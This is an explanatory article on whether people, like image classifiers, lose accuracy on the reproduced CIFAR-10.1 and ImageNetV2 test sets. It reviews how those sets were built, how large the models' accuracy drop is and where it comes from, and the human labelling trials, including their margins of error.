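# Do people lose accuracy, as image classifiers do, on reproduced ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets?

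## The reproduced test sets and the accuracy drop to be explained

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the object in it, chosen from a fixed list of classes. Researchers compare classifiers by their accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training. Through the 2010s, the usual test sets were CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and accuracy on both rose year after year.

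Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well image classifiers' scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet carry over to new images. They built a new CIFAR-10 test set by repeating the steps of the original collection (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018), then did the same for ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Every classifier they tried scored lower on the new images than on the old ones. What that drop means depends largely on whether people also lose accuracy on the new images.

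### Two benchmarks and their measures of accuracy

CIFAR-10, released in 2009, contains 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails found by entering about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, into internet search engines. Many thumbnails have little to do with the noun used to find them, so the CIFAR-10 team paid students to pick out suitable ones and then verified the students' choices.

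ImageNet is much larger, with more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes. Nearly everyone uses the version from its 2012 competition, which has 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers never released the test labels and limited how many entries each team could submit, so most publications report accuracy on the validation images, whose labels are public. For ImageNet, "original test set" here means those validation images.

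A classifier's test score matters as an estimate of how it would do on other images of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together make the estimate sound. The models must be independent of the test images, the images must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough images for chance to average out. If all three hold, a second test set from the same distribution should give nearly the same score.

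The simplest score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the single answer given matches the single official label. ImageNet results often also include top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the official label is among the classifier's five best guesses. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, or a top-5 accuracy of 84.7%, for AlexNet, the neural network whose win in the 2012 competition started the modern interest in deep learning.

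Both measures assume that one label per image is enough, but for ImageNet it often is not. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor while the official label names only one of them. Using a new human annotation of the validation images, Guo (2026) found in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 11.1% have a wrong official label and a further 30% show several labelled objects. Multi-label accuracy is the share of images for which the single answer given matches any label that reviewers judged correct. This matters for people in particular, because a person who answers "mouse" when the official label is "keyboard" has recognised the picture but is marked wrong under top-1 scoring.

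### How CIFAR-10.1 was built

The reproduced CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10.1, draws on Tiny Images, the same pool of thumbnails as the original. The original team had not used all the images under any keyword, so Recht and colleagues could take more from the same keywords. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so they could find its keyword with a simple search. The 25 most common keywords in each class, 250 in all, cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. The group used only these, partly to avoid filling the new set with rare kinds of object that the classifiers had little chance to learn.

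This matching within classes matters more than one might expect. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber" and the third most common is "stealth fighter", so a new sample of ordinary airliners would have looked quite different even though "airplane" would still be the correct label.

Two of the researchers then took the roles of the original students and supervisors. For each keyword, Author A looked through the existing CIFAR-10 images and then picked new candidates from the remaining thumbnails, following the original instruction sheet. Author B reviewed all of the roughly 9,000 candidates and removed any that seemed unclear or broke the instructions. Author A had to examine every available image only for "alley cat", a keyword that accounts for less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10. The two then drew a random sample from the remaining candidates, giving each keyword the same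 share as in the original.

In the last step, the researchers removed near-duplicates, because a test image that closely resembles a training image measures memory more than recognition. They inspected the ten nearest neighbours of each new image by eye and removed any new image that nearly repeated another new image or any image in CIFAR-10. They then drew replacements and repeated the check until nothing changed. They limited the new test set to about 2,000 images because a larger one would have forced them to accept more doubtful images from the keywords with few left. They ran no classifier on the new images until the collection was complete, so the models' errors could not influence which images they chose.

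The one remaining flaw in the new set is that ships make up only 8% of it, compared with 10% of the original. The weaker models scored around 0.3 points higher on a version with exactly 200 images per class, but the best model's drop did not change.

### How ImageNetV2 was built

ImageNet's validation images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and so do the candidates for the reproduced set, ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for the WordNet synonyms of each class. They chose photographs from the year after July 2012, just after the release of the competition data, because the original team might have used up the good pictures from its own period. For some classes they had to add a second year. They sorted results by upload date rather than Flickr's "relevance" ordering, which might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour images that such models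 recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

Most of these were unusable, a problem the original team had also faced, so both groups used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the name and definition of one class, and ticked the images that contained an object of that class, "regardless of occlusions, other objects, and clutter". At least ten workers judged every image. An image's selection frequency for a given class is the share of workers who tick it. In each grid the researchers hid at least six images from the original validation set, three from the class in question and three from a closely related one, to measure selection frequencies for old and new images with the same workers.

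The researchers needed this because they could not copy the original filter directly. The ImageNet publications do not give the level of agreement required for each class, and the workers in 2018 were different from those in 2010 to 2012. Instead, the researchers sorted each class's annotated validation images into five bands of selection frequency, from 0 to 0.2 up to 0.8 to 1, and then drew ten new images with the same spread across the bands. The spread differs a good deal between classes. Workers almost always agree about African elephants, but for the class "nail", meaning the fastener, many of them had fingernails in mind. When a band ran out of candidates, the researchers took images from the next higher one, which makes the new set slightly easier, but this happened for only 0.8% of the images. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original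 images.

Finally, the researchers reviewed all the images themselves, with ten original images of the class on screen next to the ten new ones. At one stage about half of the new "great white sharks" were statues or museum models, far more than in the original, and the researchers swapped some of these for live sharks. The final set, reached after 33 rounds, contains 10,000 images. The review does not explain the models' lower accuracy on the new set. The researchers had saved every intermediate version, and the review had raised a standard network's accuracy by about 4 points. The resulting set is the MatchedFrequency version of ImageNetV2. Two other versions favour images that more workers ticked, and models do considerably better on those.

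### The size of the drop

The 2018 report covered 30 classifiers on CIFAR-10, and the 2019 paper covered 34 on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. The accuracy drop, meaning accuracy on the original test set minus accuracy on the reproduced one, ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet the paper gives a range of 11 to 14 points in top-1 accuracy. (In its full list the convolutional networks, the standard type of neural network for images at the time, run from 10.3 to 13.6.) A few of the 2019 results, in per cent:

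| Test set | Model | Original | Reproduced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (32,000 filters) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

PyramidNet and PNASNet were the best models of their day on the two original test sets, the ResNets were very widely used, and random features is a simpler method that predates the rise of deep networks. The scores in the 2019 table are now dated. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% on ImageNet for a model trained only on the standard training images, about 3 points above the table's best ImageNet score.

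PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.1%. The winner of the 2013 competition had reached 89% and the 2014 winner 93%, so Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

### Three gaps that add up to the drop

The 2019 paper splits the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and S′ the reproduced one. Behind each stands a distribution, the notional endless supply of images from which that way of collecting draws its sample; call these D and D′. With A for a model's accuracy (the paper uses error rates, which only reverses the signs), the drop is

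A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds by definition. Its use is that each bracket has a different cause.

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which measures how far the score on the original test set overstates the model's accuracy on the distribution that test set was drawn from, because researchers made choices based on that test set. The second is the distribution gap, the change in accuracy that comes from collecting images in a slightly different way. The third is the generalization gap, which contains only random sampling error because nobody had used the new images to choose a model. The three gaps correspond closely to failures of the three conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka list.

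Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. If a model has true accuracy p and the test set has n independent images, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest at p = 0.5, where 10,000 images give half a percentage point, so 95% of samples give an accuracy within about 1 point of p. Even at a confidence level of 99.99%, the margin is at most 2 points, while the ImageNet drops are more than 10. CIFAR-10.1 is smaller, and its 95% margin is around 1.2 points for a typical network, but such a network loses 8 points. Even the model with the smallest drop has 95% intervals that do not overlap, with 98.1 to 98.6 on the original set and 94.5 to 96.4 on the new one.

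Near-duplicates of training images, a known difference between the two CIFAR-10 test sets, also explain very little of the accuracy drop. While screening their own images, the researchers found that about 800 images in the original test set, or 8%, nearly repeat a training image. Most classifiers get almost all of these right. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the near-duplicates, its accuracy a on the rest satisfies 0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08, so a ≈ 0.924. The near-duplicates therefore raise its original score by about 0.6 points.

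### The case against adaptive overfitting

That leaves the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap, and before 2018 many researchers would have expected the first to explain the drop. Researchers see how earlier models scored on the test set before they design the next one, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains, and over many rounds the designs may come to suit the particular images in that set. This is called adaptive overfitting. The risk is small when someone designs a hundred models without looking at the test set and scores them all at once. But by 2018, researchers had been using scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to guide new designs for almost ten years.

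If adaptive overfitting were behind the drop, it should be worst in the latest models, which come after the most rounds of tuning. Their gains on the original set would then be partly illusory and would shrink on new images, and some newer models might fall behind older ones. Neither happened. On CIFAR-10 no model moved by more than four places in the ranking, and on ImageNet none moved by more than five. The scores lie close to straight lines:

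CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. The 2018 report, with fewer models, had found a slope of 1.62 for CIFAR-10. A slope above 1 means that each point of accuracy gained on the original test set came, on average, with more than one point on the new one. From ResNet-110 to the best PyramidNet, accuracy rises by 4.9 points on the original CIFAR-10 test set and by 10.3 points on CIFAR-10.1. From AlexNet to PNASNet, it rises by 26.4 points on ImageNet and by 28.2 points on ImageNetV2. Some gains that were small on the original test set were larger on the new one. For example, Cutout, a training method that blanks out part of each image, added 0.12 points to one network's accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set and about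 1.5 points on the new one.

Later work has mostly accepted this reading. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), which critically re-examines how ImageNetV2 was assembled, also treats the slope as evidence against adaptive overfitting, but it explains the drop differently. It is less clear why so much reuse of the test sets did so little damage. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may use test sets with enough restraint to protect them, or that the models people train in practice may be too similar for choosing among them to exploit chance features of the images. They find little in their data to favour either explanation.

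However, a slope above 1 doesn't rule out all adaptive overfitting, because a harder test set can produce such a slope by itself. If the new images doubled every model's error rate, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old set would correspond to two points on the new one. Mild overfitting that increased as models improved could lower that slope and still leave it above 1. The lines exclude only overfitting strong enough to cancel the gains.

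Recht and colleagues say they cannot rule out a second possibility, that any reuse of a test set might make every model lose roughly the same number of points. Such a uniform loss would change neither the ranking of the models nor the slope of the line. This is a greater worry for ImageNet, where the drop is close to constant. Extending the ImageNet line to a model with a perfect original score still gives a drop of about 9 points, though a straight line is a poor guide that far outside the range of the data.

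Two kinds of evidence make a large constant penalty unlikely. The first comes from the same paper. The researchers set aside five batches of 50,000 ImageNet training images. For each batch, they trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining training images and the old validation set, then tested it on the batch. If the network's design had come to suit the particular validation images, it should have done worse on the batches. Its top-5 accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.7% on all five, against 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. Three CIFAR-10 networks showed the same pattern. The researchers caution that people also tune their models to do well on the training images, so the batches are not entirely free of this effect either.

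The second kind comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants see their scores on one set of data while the organisers hold back another from the same distribution, which allows a comparison that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lack. Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred of these competitions in a follow-up study and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the study and calls it deeply surprising. Kaggle competitions are not ImageNet, so overfitting could still have inflated the original scores by a point or so, but ten points is very hard to believe.

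### What human accuracy would decide

The remaining explanation is the distribution gap, which is the leading hypothesis of Recht and colleagues. It is incomplete because it means only that models do worse on images collected for the reproduced test sets. The paper's abstract attributes the drop to slightly "harder" images (the quotation marks are in the original), and "harder" can mean two things.

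The new images may have more intrinsic difficulty, meaning they are harder for any observer, including people, because the object is smaller, half hidden, or easy to mistake for something else, for example. In that case, classifiers behave much as people would, and the drop mainly shows that the second collection is harder than the first. Or the new images may be no harder, and the drop shows model brittleness, a loss of accuracy under small changes in image collection that don't affect people's accuracy. Model scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, since every model in the tables might share the same weakness. Human accuracy on both sets would provide an independent comparison, and the 2019 paper lists it among the open questions.

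If intrinsic difficulty explains the whole drop, people should lose as much accuracy as models with the same original accuracy. For example, a person who followed the models' trend on CIFAR-10 and scored 95% on the original images would score about 88% on CIFAR-10.1. If brittleness explains the whole drop, people should score the same on both sets, apart from chance variation. If both contribute, people should lose some accuracy, but less than models with the same original accuracy.

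In a fair trial, the same people must label images from both sets, in mixed order and without knowing which set each image comes from, so that each person's accuracy can be compared between the sets. They need to label many images. At 90% accuracy, 100 images from each set leave a 95% margin of error of about 8 points on the difference, as large as the drop in question, while 1,000 from each bring it below 3. On ImageNet, they also need to learn the 1,000 classes, many of which are breeds and species that most people cannot name. Otherwise, their scores will mainly reflect how many class names they know. The scoring must also allow for images with more than one correct label, since a reproduced set with more of these would lower human top-1 accuracy even if everyone recognized what was in the pictures.

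CIFAR-10, by contrast, may be too easy for people's accuracy to show which test set is harder. It has only ten everyday classes, so people may label nearly every ordinary image correctly in both sets. An experiment with CIFAR-10 is more likely to find a difference if it uses images that people sometimes get wrong.

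## The human trial on the hardest CIFAR-10 images

Recht and colleagues described an experiment of this kind in an appendix to their 2019 paper. They had first inspected the CIFAR-10.1 images that none of their models classified correctly, and found all of them valid and recognisable. However, they worried that this judgement was biased because they had built the test set themselves. They presumably also knew the labels, which make unclear images much easier to recognise. They therefore asked other people to label images from both test sets without knowing which set each image came from.

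### Design and results

The researchers counted how many of their models got each image wrong, then took the roughly 5% of each test set that the most models had missed. They kept all the images tied at the cut-off, which gave 500 images from the original test set and 115 from CIFAR-10.1. Nine graduate students from three research groups at Berkeley labelled these images, choosing one of the ten class names for each. The images from the two sets appeared in random order.

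| Participant | Original images (%) | New images (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 83 | 2 |
| 2 | 83 | 81 | 2 |
| 3 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 4 | 79 | 84 | −5 |
| 5 | 76 | 77 | −1 |
| 6 | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| 7 | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| 8 | 74 | 76 | −2 |
| 9 | 67 | 71 | −4 |
| Mean | 77.2 | 78.0 | −0.8 |

Scores ranged from 67 to 85% on the original images and from 71 to 84% on the new ones. Four participants did better on the original images and five on the new ones. On average, participants scored 0.8 points higher on the new images.

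The appendix concludes that the new test set does not seem significantly harder for people, but it calls the experiment a "preliminary study". The paper's closing section makes the claim more strongly, taking the result as a sign that the extra difficulty affects models but not people, though it also calls for more human trials on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Some of the design is good. Each person labelled images from both sets, which matters because participants' accuracy on the original images differed by as much as 18 points. The images were also hard enough that people made many mistakes.

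### How people do on the original test set

Human accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set provides a baseline for the 77% score. Andrej Karpathy classified CIFAR-10 images by hand in 2011, when the best program reached about 80% (*Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, 2011). Ho-Phuoc ran a much larger trial for *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), dividing the 10,000 original test images into ten groups of 1,000 and having six students label each group. The students could study the training images beforehand, had no time limit and could take a break after every 50 images. Their average accuracy was 93.9%, plus or minus 1.5, and the best student in each group averaged 95.8%. The best network in the comparison scored 97.0%.

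Less careful labellers do much worse. *CIFAR-N* contains three crowd workers' labels for each CIFAR-10 training image. On a sample of 10,000 images, *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that these labels matched the official ones only 81.9 to 82.8% of the time. Measured human accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore depends heavily on who labels the images and how.

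Ho-Phuoc's students are the closest match to the Berkeley participants. On the full set, the students averaged about 17 points higher than the nine Berkeley participants did on the hardest images, and about 9 points higher than the best of the nine, who scored 85%. Differences in the people or the software could explain some of this gap, but probably not much. Images that are hard for models are harder for people too, at least at 32 by 32 pixels.

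Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) chose CIFAR-10 for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* partly because its images are low-resolution. People make so few errors on sharp images of distinct objects that a modest number of answers reveals little. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 labels for the original test images, around 51 per image, from 2,571 crowd workers. Most of the disagreement fell on about 30% of the images.

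The CIFAR-10H workers most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks, even though they saw the images enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020, *Capturing human categorization of natural images*). *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* compared these confusions with those of neural networks and found a broadly similar pattern.

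But people and models share only some of their errors. The original images in the trial make up 5% of the test set, and the Berkeley students mislabelled 23% of them. Errors at that rate would account for only about 1.1 of the 6.1 percentage points that Ho-Phuoc's students lost on the full set. If the two groups are comparable, roughly four-fifths of human errors fall on images outside the models' hardest 5%.

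Ho-Phuoc found the same mismatch when he sorted the images by how many of the six students had missed them. On images that at least three students missed, even LeNet, a simple early network with 81% accuracy overall, did better than the students. His best network still missed 1.4% of the 7,929 images that all six students got right. Choosing images by one observer's mistakes makes any other observer look good by comparison, so people's ability to label most of the images that the models miss is weak evidence that people are better at the task. The useful comparison in the Berkeley trial is between the old images and the new ones.

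### The margin of error

The 1,035 answers from nine people labelling 115 new images are not independent, because an image that misleads one person is more likely to mislead others. In Ho-Phuoc's counts, two students who saw the same image were both wrong about 1.9% of the time, while independent errors would have coincided 0.4% of the time. This gives a correlation ρ of about 0.27 between two people's errors on the same image.

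If k people each label the same n images, their answers are worth about

kn / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.27, the 1,035 answers on new images shrink to about 330, and the 4,500 on original images shrink to about 1,420. The 95% margin of error on the mean drop is then

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22/330 + 0.77 × 0.23/1,420) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 points. So the result is compatible with anything from people doing nearly 6 points better on the new hard images to doing about 4 points worse.

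This estimate uses the correlation from the whole test set, which could differ for the hard images alone. In the extreme case where all nine people always succeed or fail on the same images, the margin would be a little over 8 points, and a true loss of 7 points would still fit the data. There is also a small discrepancy in the paper, whose confidence intervals for the new images match a sample of 100, not 115. With 100 images, the 5-point margin would grow by about 0.3 points.

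The nine individual differences range from −5 to 4 points. Chance alone would spread them about as widely with samples of this size, so they don't show that some people cope better than others with the new images.

A more serious limit is that the trial covered only the hardest 5% of the images. If people really did lose 7 points on those and nothing on the rest, their accuracy on the whole set would fall by 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 points, while the models lost between 3 and 15. Whether people do worse on CIFAR-10.1 as a whole depends almost entirely on the other 95% of the images.

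### What the hardest 5% can show about the rest

The trial would still be informative about the rest if the new images were all harder in the same way. ResNet-110's error rate rose from 6.5 to 14.8%, which multiplies its odds of error by about 2.5. If every new image raised people's odds of error by the same factor, their accuracy on the hardest images would drop from 77% to around 60%. Their accuracy did not fall by anything close to that amount, which would be far outside the margin of error. The trial is therefore good evidence against a general loss of clarity that affects people and models alike.

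The trial could have missed a different change, in which CIFAR-10.1 contained more hard images but they were no harder than those in the original. The researchers took nearly the same share of both sets, so the number of hard images in each set could not affect the result.

The model scores suggest that this matters a great deal. ResNet-110 misses about 650 of the 10,000 original test images and just under 300 of the roughly 2,000 new ones. The trial included 500 original and 115 new images. Even if the network missed all of these, it also missed about 150 original images outside the trial (1.5% of the original set) and about 180 new ones (9% of CIFAR-10.1). Images that the participants never saw would then account for about 7.5 points of the network's 8.3-point drop.

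A made-up example shows what this could mean for people. Suppose every image is either ordinary or hard, and hard images make up 5% of the original set and 15% of the new one. Suppose also that a network gets 97% of ordinary images and 20% of hard ones right, while people get 95% and 78%.

| | Ordinary images (%) | Hard images (%) | Original set (%) | New set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
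| Network | 97 | 20 | 93.2 | 85.5 | 7.7 |
| People | 95 | 78 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 1.7 |

The hardest 5% of each set would consist entirely of hard images. People would score 78% on both samples, so a trial like the one at Berkeley would show no drop. But people would score 1.7 points lower on the whole new set than on the whole original, because the new set would be harder.

In this example, replacing an ordinary image with a hard one lowers the network's accuracy on that image by 77 points and people's by only 17, less than a quarter as much. If the images behind the models' extra errors are like those in the trial, people should lose much less accuracy than models, even if CIFAR-10.1 has far more such images. This is a better argument that models are at least somewhat brittle than the −0.8 figure alone.

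It still relies on a guess about images that nobody in the trial labelled. The new set could also contain more images that confuse people but not models, and the trial would have missed nearly all of these because it selected images by the models' errors. The 115 new images are also nearly 6% of CIFAR-10.1, a larger share than the 500 original images are of their test set, so the new sample extends slightly further into the easier images. This probably raised people's accuracy on the new set a little, but hardly enough to matter next to a margin of 5 points.

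Some changes to CIFAR-10 images hurt models much more than people. When Ho-Phuoc added random noise to the original test images, his best network's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 60.9%. One person who had not taken part in the main trial labelled 1,000 of the noisy images and scored 90.1%. But this was a single person, and CIFAR-10.1 has no such deliberate distortion.

### A trial on the whole of CIFAR-10.1

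No human trial on the whole of CIFAR-10.1 seems to have been published. Peterson and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1 to test their networks, but they collected human labels only for the original test set. Comparing people's accuracy on the two sets would also require comparable human labels for the new images, preferably from the same people.

The trial would not need to be very large. Someone who scores 93.9% on the original set, like Ho-Phuoc's average student, would lose about 8 points on CIFAR-10.1 if they followed the models' trend. Suppose people labelled 2,000 images from each set, mixed together, with six answers per image. If the correlation between errors were the same as before, the margin of error would be about 1 point. That is small enough to distinguish intrinsic difficulty from brittleness, and to detect a mixture of the two in which people lose, say, 3 points.

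The trial would take 24,000 answers, compared with 60,000 in Ho-Phuoc's. Peterson and colleagues paid workers $1.50 to label 200 images. At that rate, the answers would cost about $180, although the low accuracy of the *CIFAR-N* labels suggests that paying more for careful work would be worthwhile.

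## The human trial on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

A human trial on ImageNet covered ordinary images as well as hard ones. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five trained people label 1,000 images from the original test set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. Each person's accuracy differed by at most 1 percentage point between the two sets, while the 72 models in the comparison lost roughly 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2.

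### The 2015 baseline

Until then, the usual figure for human accuracy on ImageNet came from the organisers of the ImageNet competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe an experiment in which two annotators labelled a random sample of the competition's hidden test images. A list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs of each, appeared beside each image. The annotator picked five classes, so the result was a top-5 score.

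The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and had an error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 competition, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. The second annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right class was on the list.

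Researchers soon tried to build networks that could beat the human error rate of 5.1%. In early 2015, Microsoft announced that a network built by its researchers in Beijing had reached 4.94%, surpassing people for the first time. The evidence for this was weak. The human figure came from one person, and with 1,500 images its margin of error is about 1.1 points, far more than the difference between the two figures. Top-5 scoring also leaves much of ImageNet's difficulty untested. The dataset has five classes of turtle, so anyone who recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of a correct answer.

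The baseline predates ImageNetV2, so it could not measure human accuracy on the new images, but its analysis of human errors shaped the later trial. In 37% of the first annotator's errors, the annotator confused similar species or breeds. Another 24% happened because the annotator did not know that a class existed, and 5% because 13 examples were too few to show how varied a class could be. Shankar and colleagues designed their training to reduce all three kinds of error.

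### An answer key with several labels per image

Their trial ran from November 2018 to January 2020 and had four phases. The team wrote an answer key, trained the labelers, had them label the test images, and then corrected the key. The five labelers, known only as A to E, all co-wrote the paper.

In the first phase, A, B and C decided which labels were correct for 20,000 images from the original test set and 20,683 from the three versions of ImageNetV2. Checking every image against 1,000 classes would have taken too long, so they started from the answers of 72 ImageNet models released between 2012 and 2018. These models had given 182,597 distinct answers, about 4.5 per image. Over three months, the three labelers marked each answer correct or incorrect.

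Some images had more than one correct label. Some show several objects, such as a photograph of a groom and a gown with a picket fence in the background, whose official label is "picket fence". Some classes also contain others. ImageNet has a class called "tusker", meaning any animal with visible tusks, so an African elephant with tusks has two correct labels. In other images, nobody can tell which label is right, as with a shoreline that could belong to a lake or the sea.

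Of the original images, 18.2% had more than one correct label, with an average of 2.3 labels each. The true share is probably higher, because the reviewers considered only labels that some model had proposed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put the share at 33.3% after marking every object that stands out at first sight.

The median model's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy. The order of the models hardly changed, but their multi-label accuracy dropped less on ImageNetV2 than their top-1 accuracy did.

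The team also marked some images as problematic. According to the documentation for the labels at TensorFlow, a machine learning software library, the criteria include a wrong or unclear official label, a drawing instead of a photograph, and heavy editing. The documentation recommends ignoring these images and counting an answer as correct if the reviewers could not agree on it. Judging from the trial's percentages, about 980 of the 1,000 images in each set were scored, so Shankar and colleagues presumably left out the problematic ones too.

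### Training and labelling

The second phase began on 14 October 2019, after A, B and C had gone six months without looking at the data. For about nine weeks, all five labelers practised on 3,000 original images that were not part of the test, and did not practise on ImageNetV2. The software showed them immediately whether each answer was right, and they set themselves extra exercises on the groups they found hardest, such as terriers, monkeys, insects and rays. A dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped them with difficult cases among the 118 dog breeds. The team recorded what it learned in a 400-page labelling guide, with detailed entries for 431 classes.

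In the third phase, each person labelled the same 2,000 images over 28 days, giving one answer per image. Half the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, with one image per class in each half. While labelling, people could consult the guide and 100 training images for each class, compared with 13 in the 2015 experiment. They could also search the class names or browse them as a tree, which helps with classes they might forget.

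Labelers spent a median of 26 seconds per image. The median labeler took 36 hours for the whole task, or about 65 seconds per image on average. The average is much higher than the median because a minority of images took very long, in one case 40 minutes.

The fourth phase was necessary because the first answer key contained only labels that models had proposed, so a person who correctly named an object that no model had named would have been marked wrong. The five labelers reviewed the key for all 2,000 images. They could not look up their own answers, and the researchers added random model answers so that every image had both human and model answers to judge. The labelers left the labels unchanged for 1,320 images, added labels for 531 and modified labels for 239. Some images evidently had labels both added and modified. The labelers made the modifications largely because they now knew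 much more about the classes than A, B and C had known a year earlier.

### Results

The table gives multi-label accuracy for the five people and three models. ResNet-50 is a standard network trained on ImageNet alone. AdvProp is a larger network whose training included images altered to mislead it. FixRes, the best model in the comparison, was first trained on a billion Instagram photographs.

| Labeler or model | Original images (%) | ImageNetV2 images (%) | Drop (points) |
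|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |

(The drops come from unrounded accuracies, so they can differ by 0.1 from the figures beside them.)

On average, people scored 95.2% on the original images and 94.6% on the new ones, a drop of about half a point. Human D and FixRes were almost equally accurate on the original images, with about 42 and 44 errors. On the new images, D made about 51 errors and FixRes made about 102.

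This result answers the question more directly than the CIFAR-10 trial could, because the images were sampled at random from the whole of each test set and the scoring allowed for images with more than one correct label.

The new images, then, are barely "harder" for people, to use Recht and colleagues' word. Shankar and colleagues also note that human performance proves that a classifier can have the same accuracy on both sets. The human result has influenced how researchers judge models. For instance, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites it in support of the premise that an ideal robust classifier would show no substantial gap between two such test sets.

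The abstract of the dissertation *From Distribution Shift to Kernel Methods*, which reflects an earlier stage of the work with 30,000 annotated images, gives different figures for the same trial. It puts the median labeler 1.5 points ahead of the best model on the original images and 6.2 points ahead on ImageNetV2, compared with 0.2 and 5.2 points in the final paper. The drops in accuracy from the original images to ImageNetV2 changed much less, with earlier figures of under 1 point for people and 5.4 points for the best model.

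### The margin of error

Someone who labels 980 images from each set and gets about 95% right has a 95% margin of error on the drop of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05/980) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 points either way. None of the five individual drops is distinguishable from zero. But a single person's result also cannot rule out a modest loss, and D's drop of 0.9 would fit a true drop of nearly 3 points.

All five people labelled the same images, so a sample from ImageNetV2 with unusually many obscure terriers would have lowered all their scores together. Averaging their scores therefore doesn't divide the margin by √5, to about 0.9 points, as it would if each person had labelled different images.

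The formula used for the CIFAR-10 trial also applies here, but it requires a value for ρ, the correlation between two people's errors on the same image. In 2015, two annotators labeled the same 204 images. The first alone missed 6, the second alone missed 19, and both missed 5, which gives ρ ≈ 0.25. The correlation may have been somewhat higher in the later trial, since all five people missed the same 10 images out of 2,000. If their errors had been independent, even one such image would have been very unlikely.

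With ρ = 0.3, five answers carry about as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and the margin on the average drop is about 1.3 points. The average human drop therefore lies between −0.8 and 1.8 points. Even with unlimited labelers, the margin for these images would have fallen only to about 1.1 points, so a more precise estimate would need more images.

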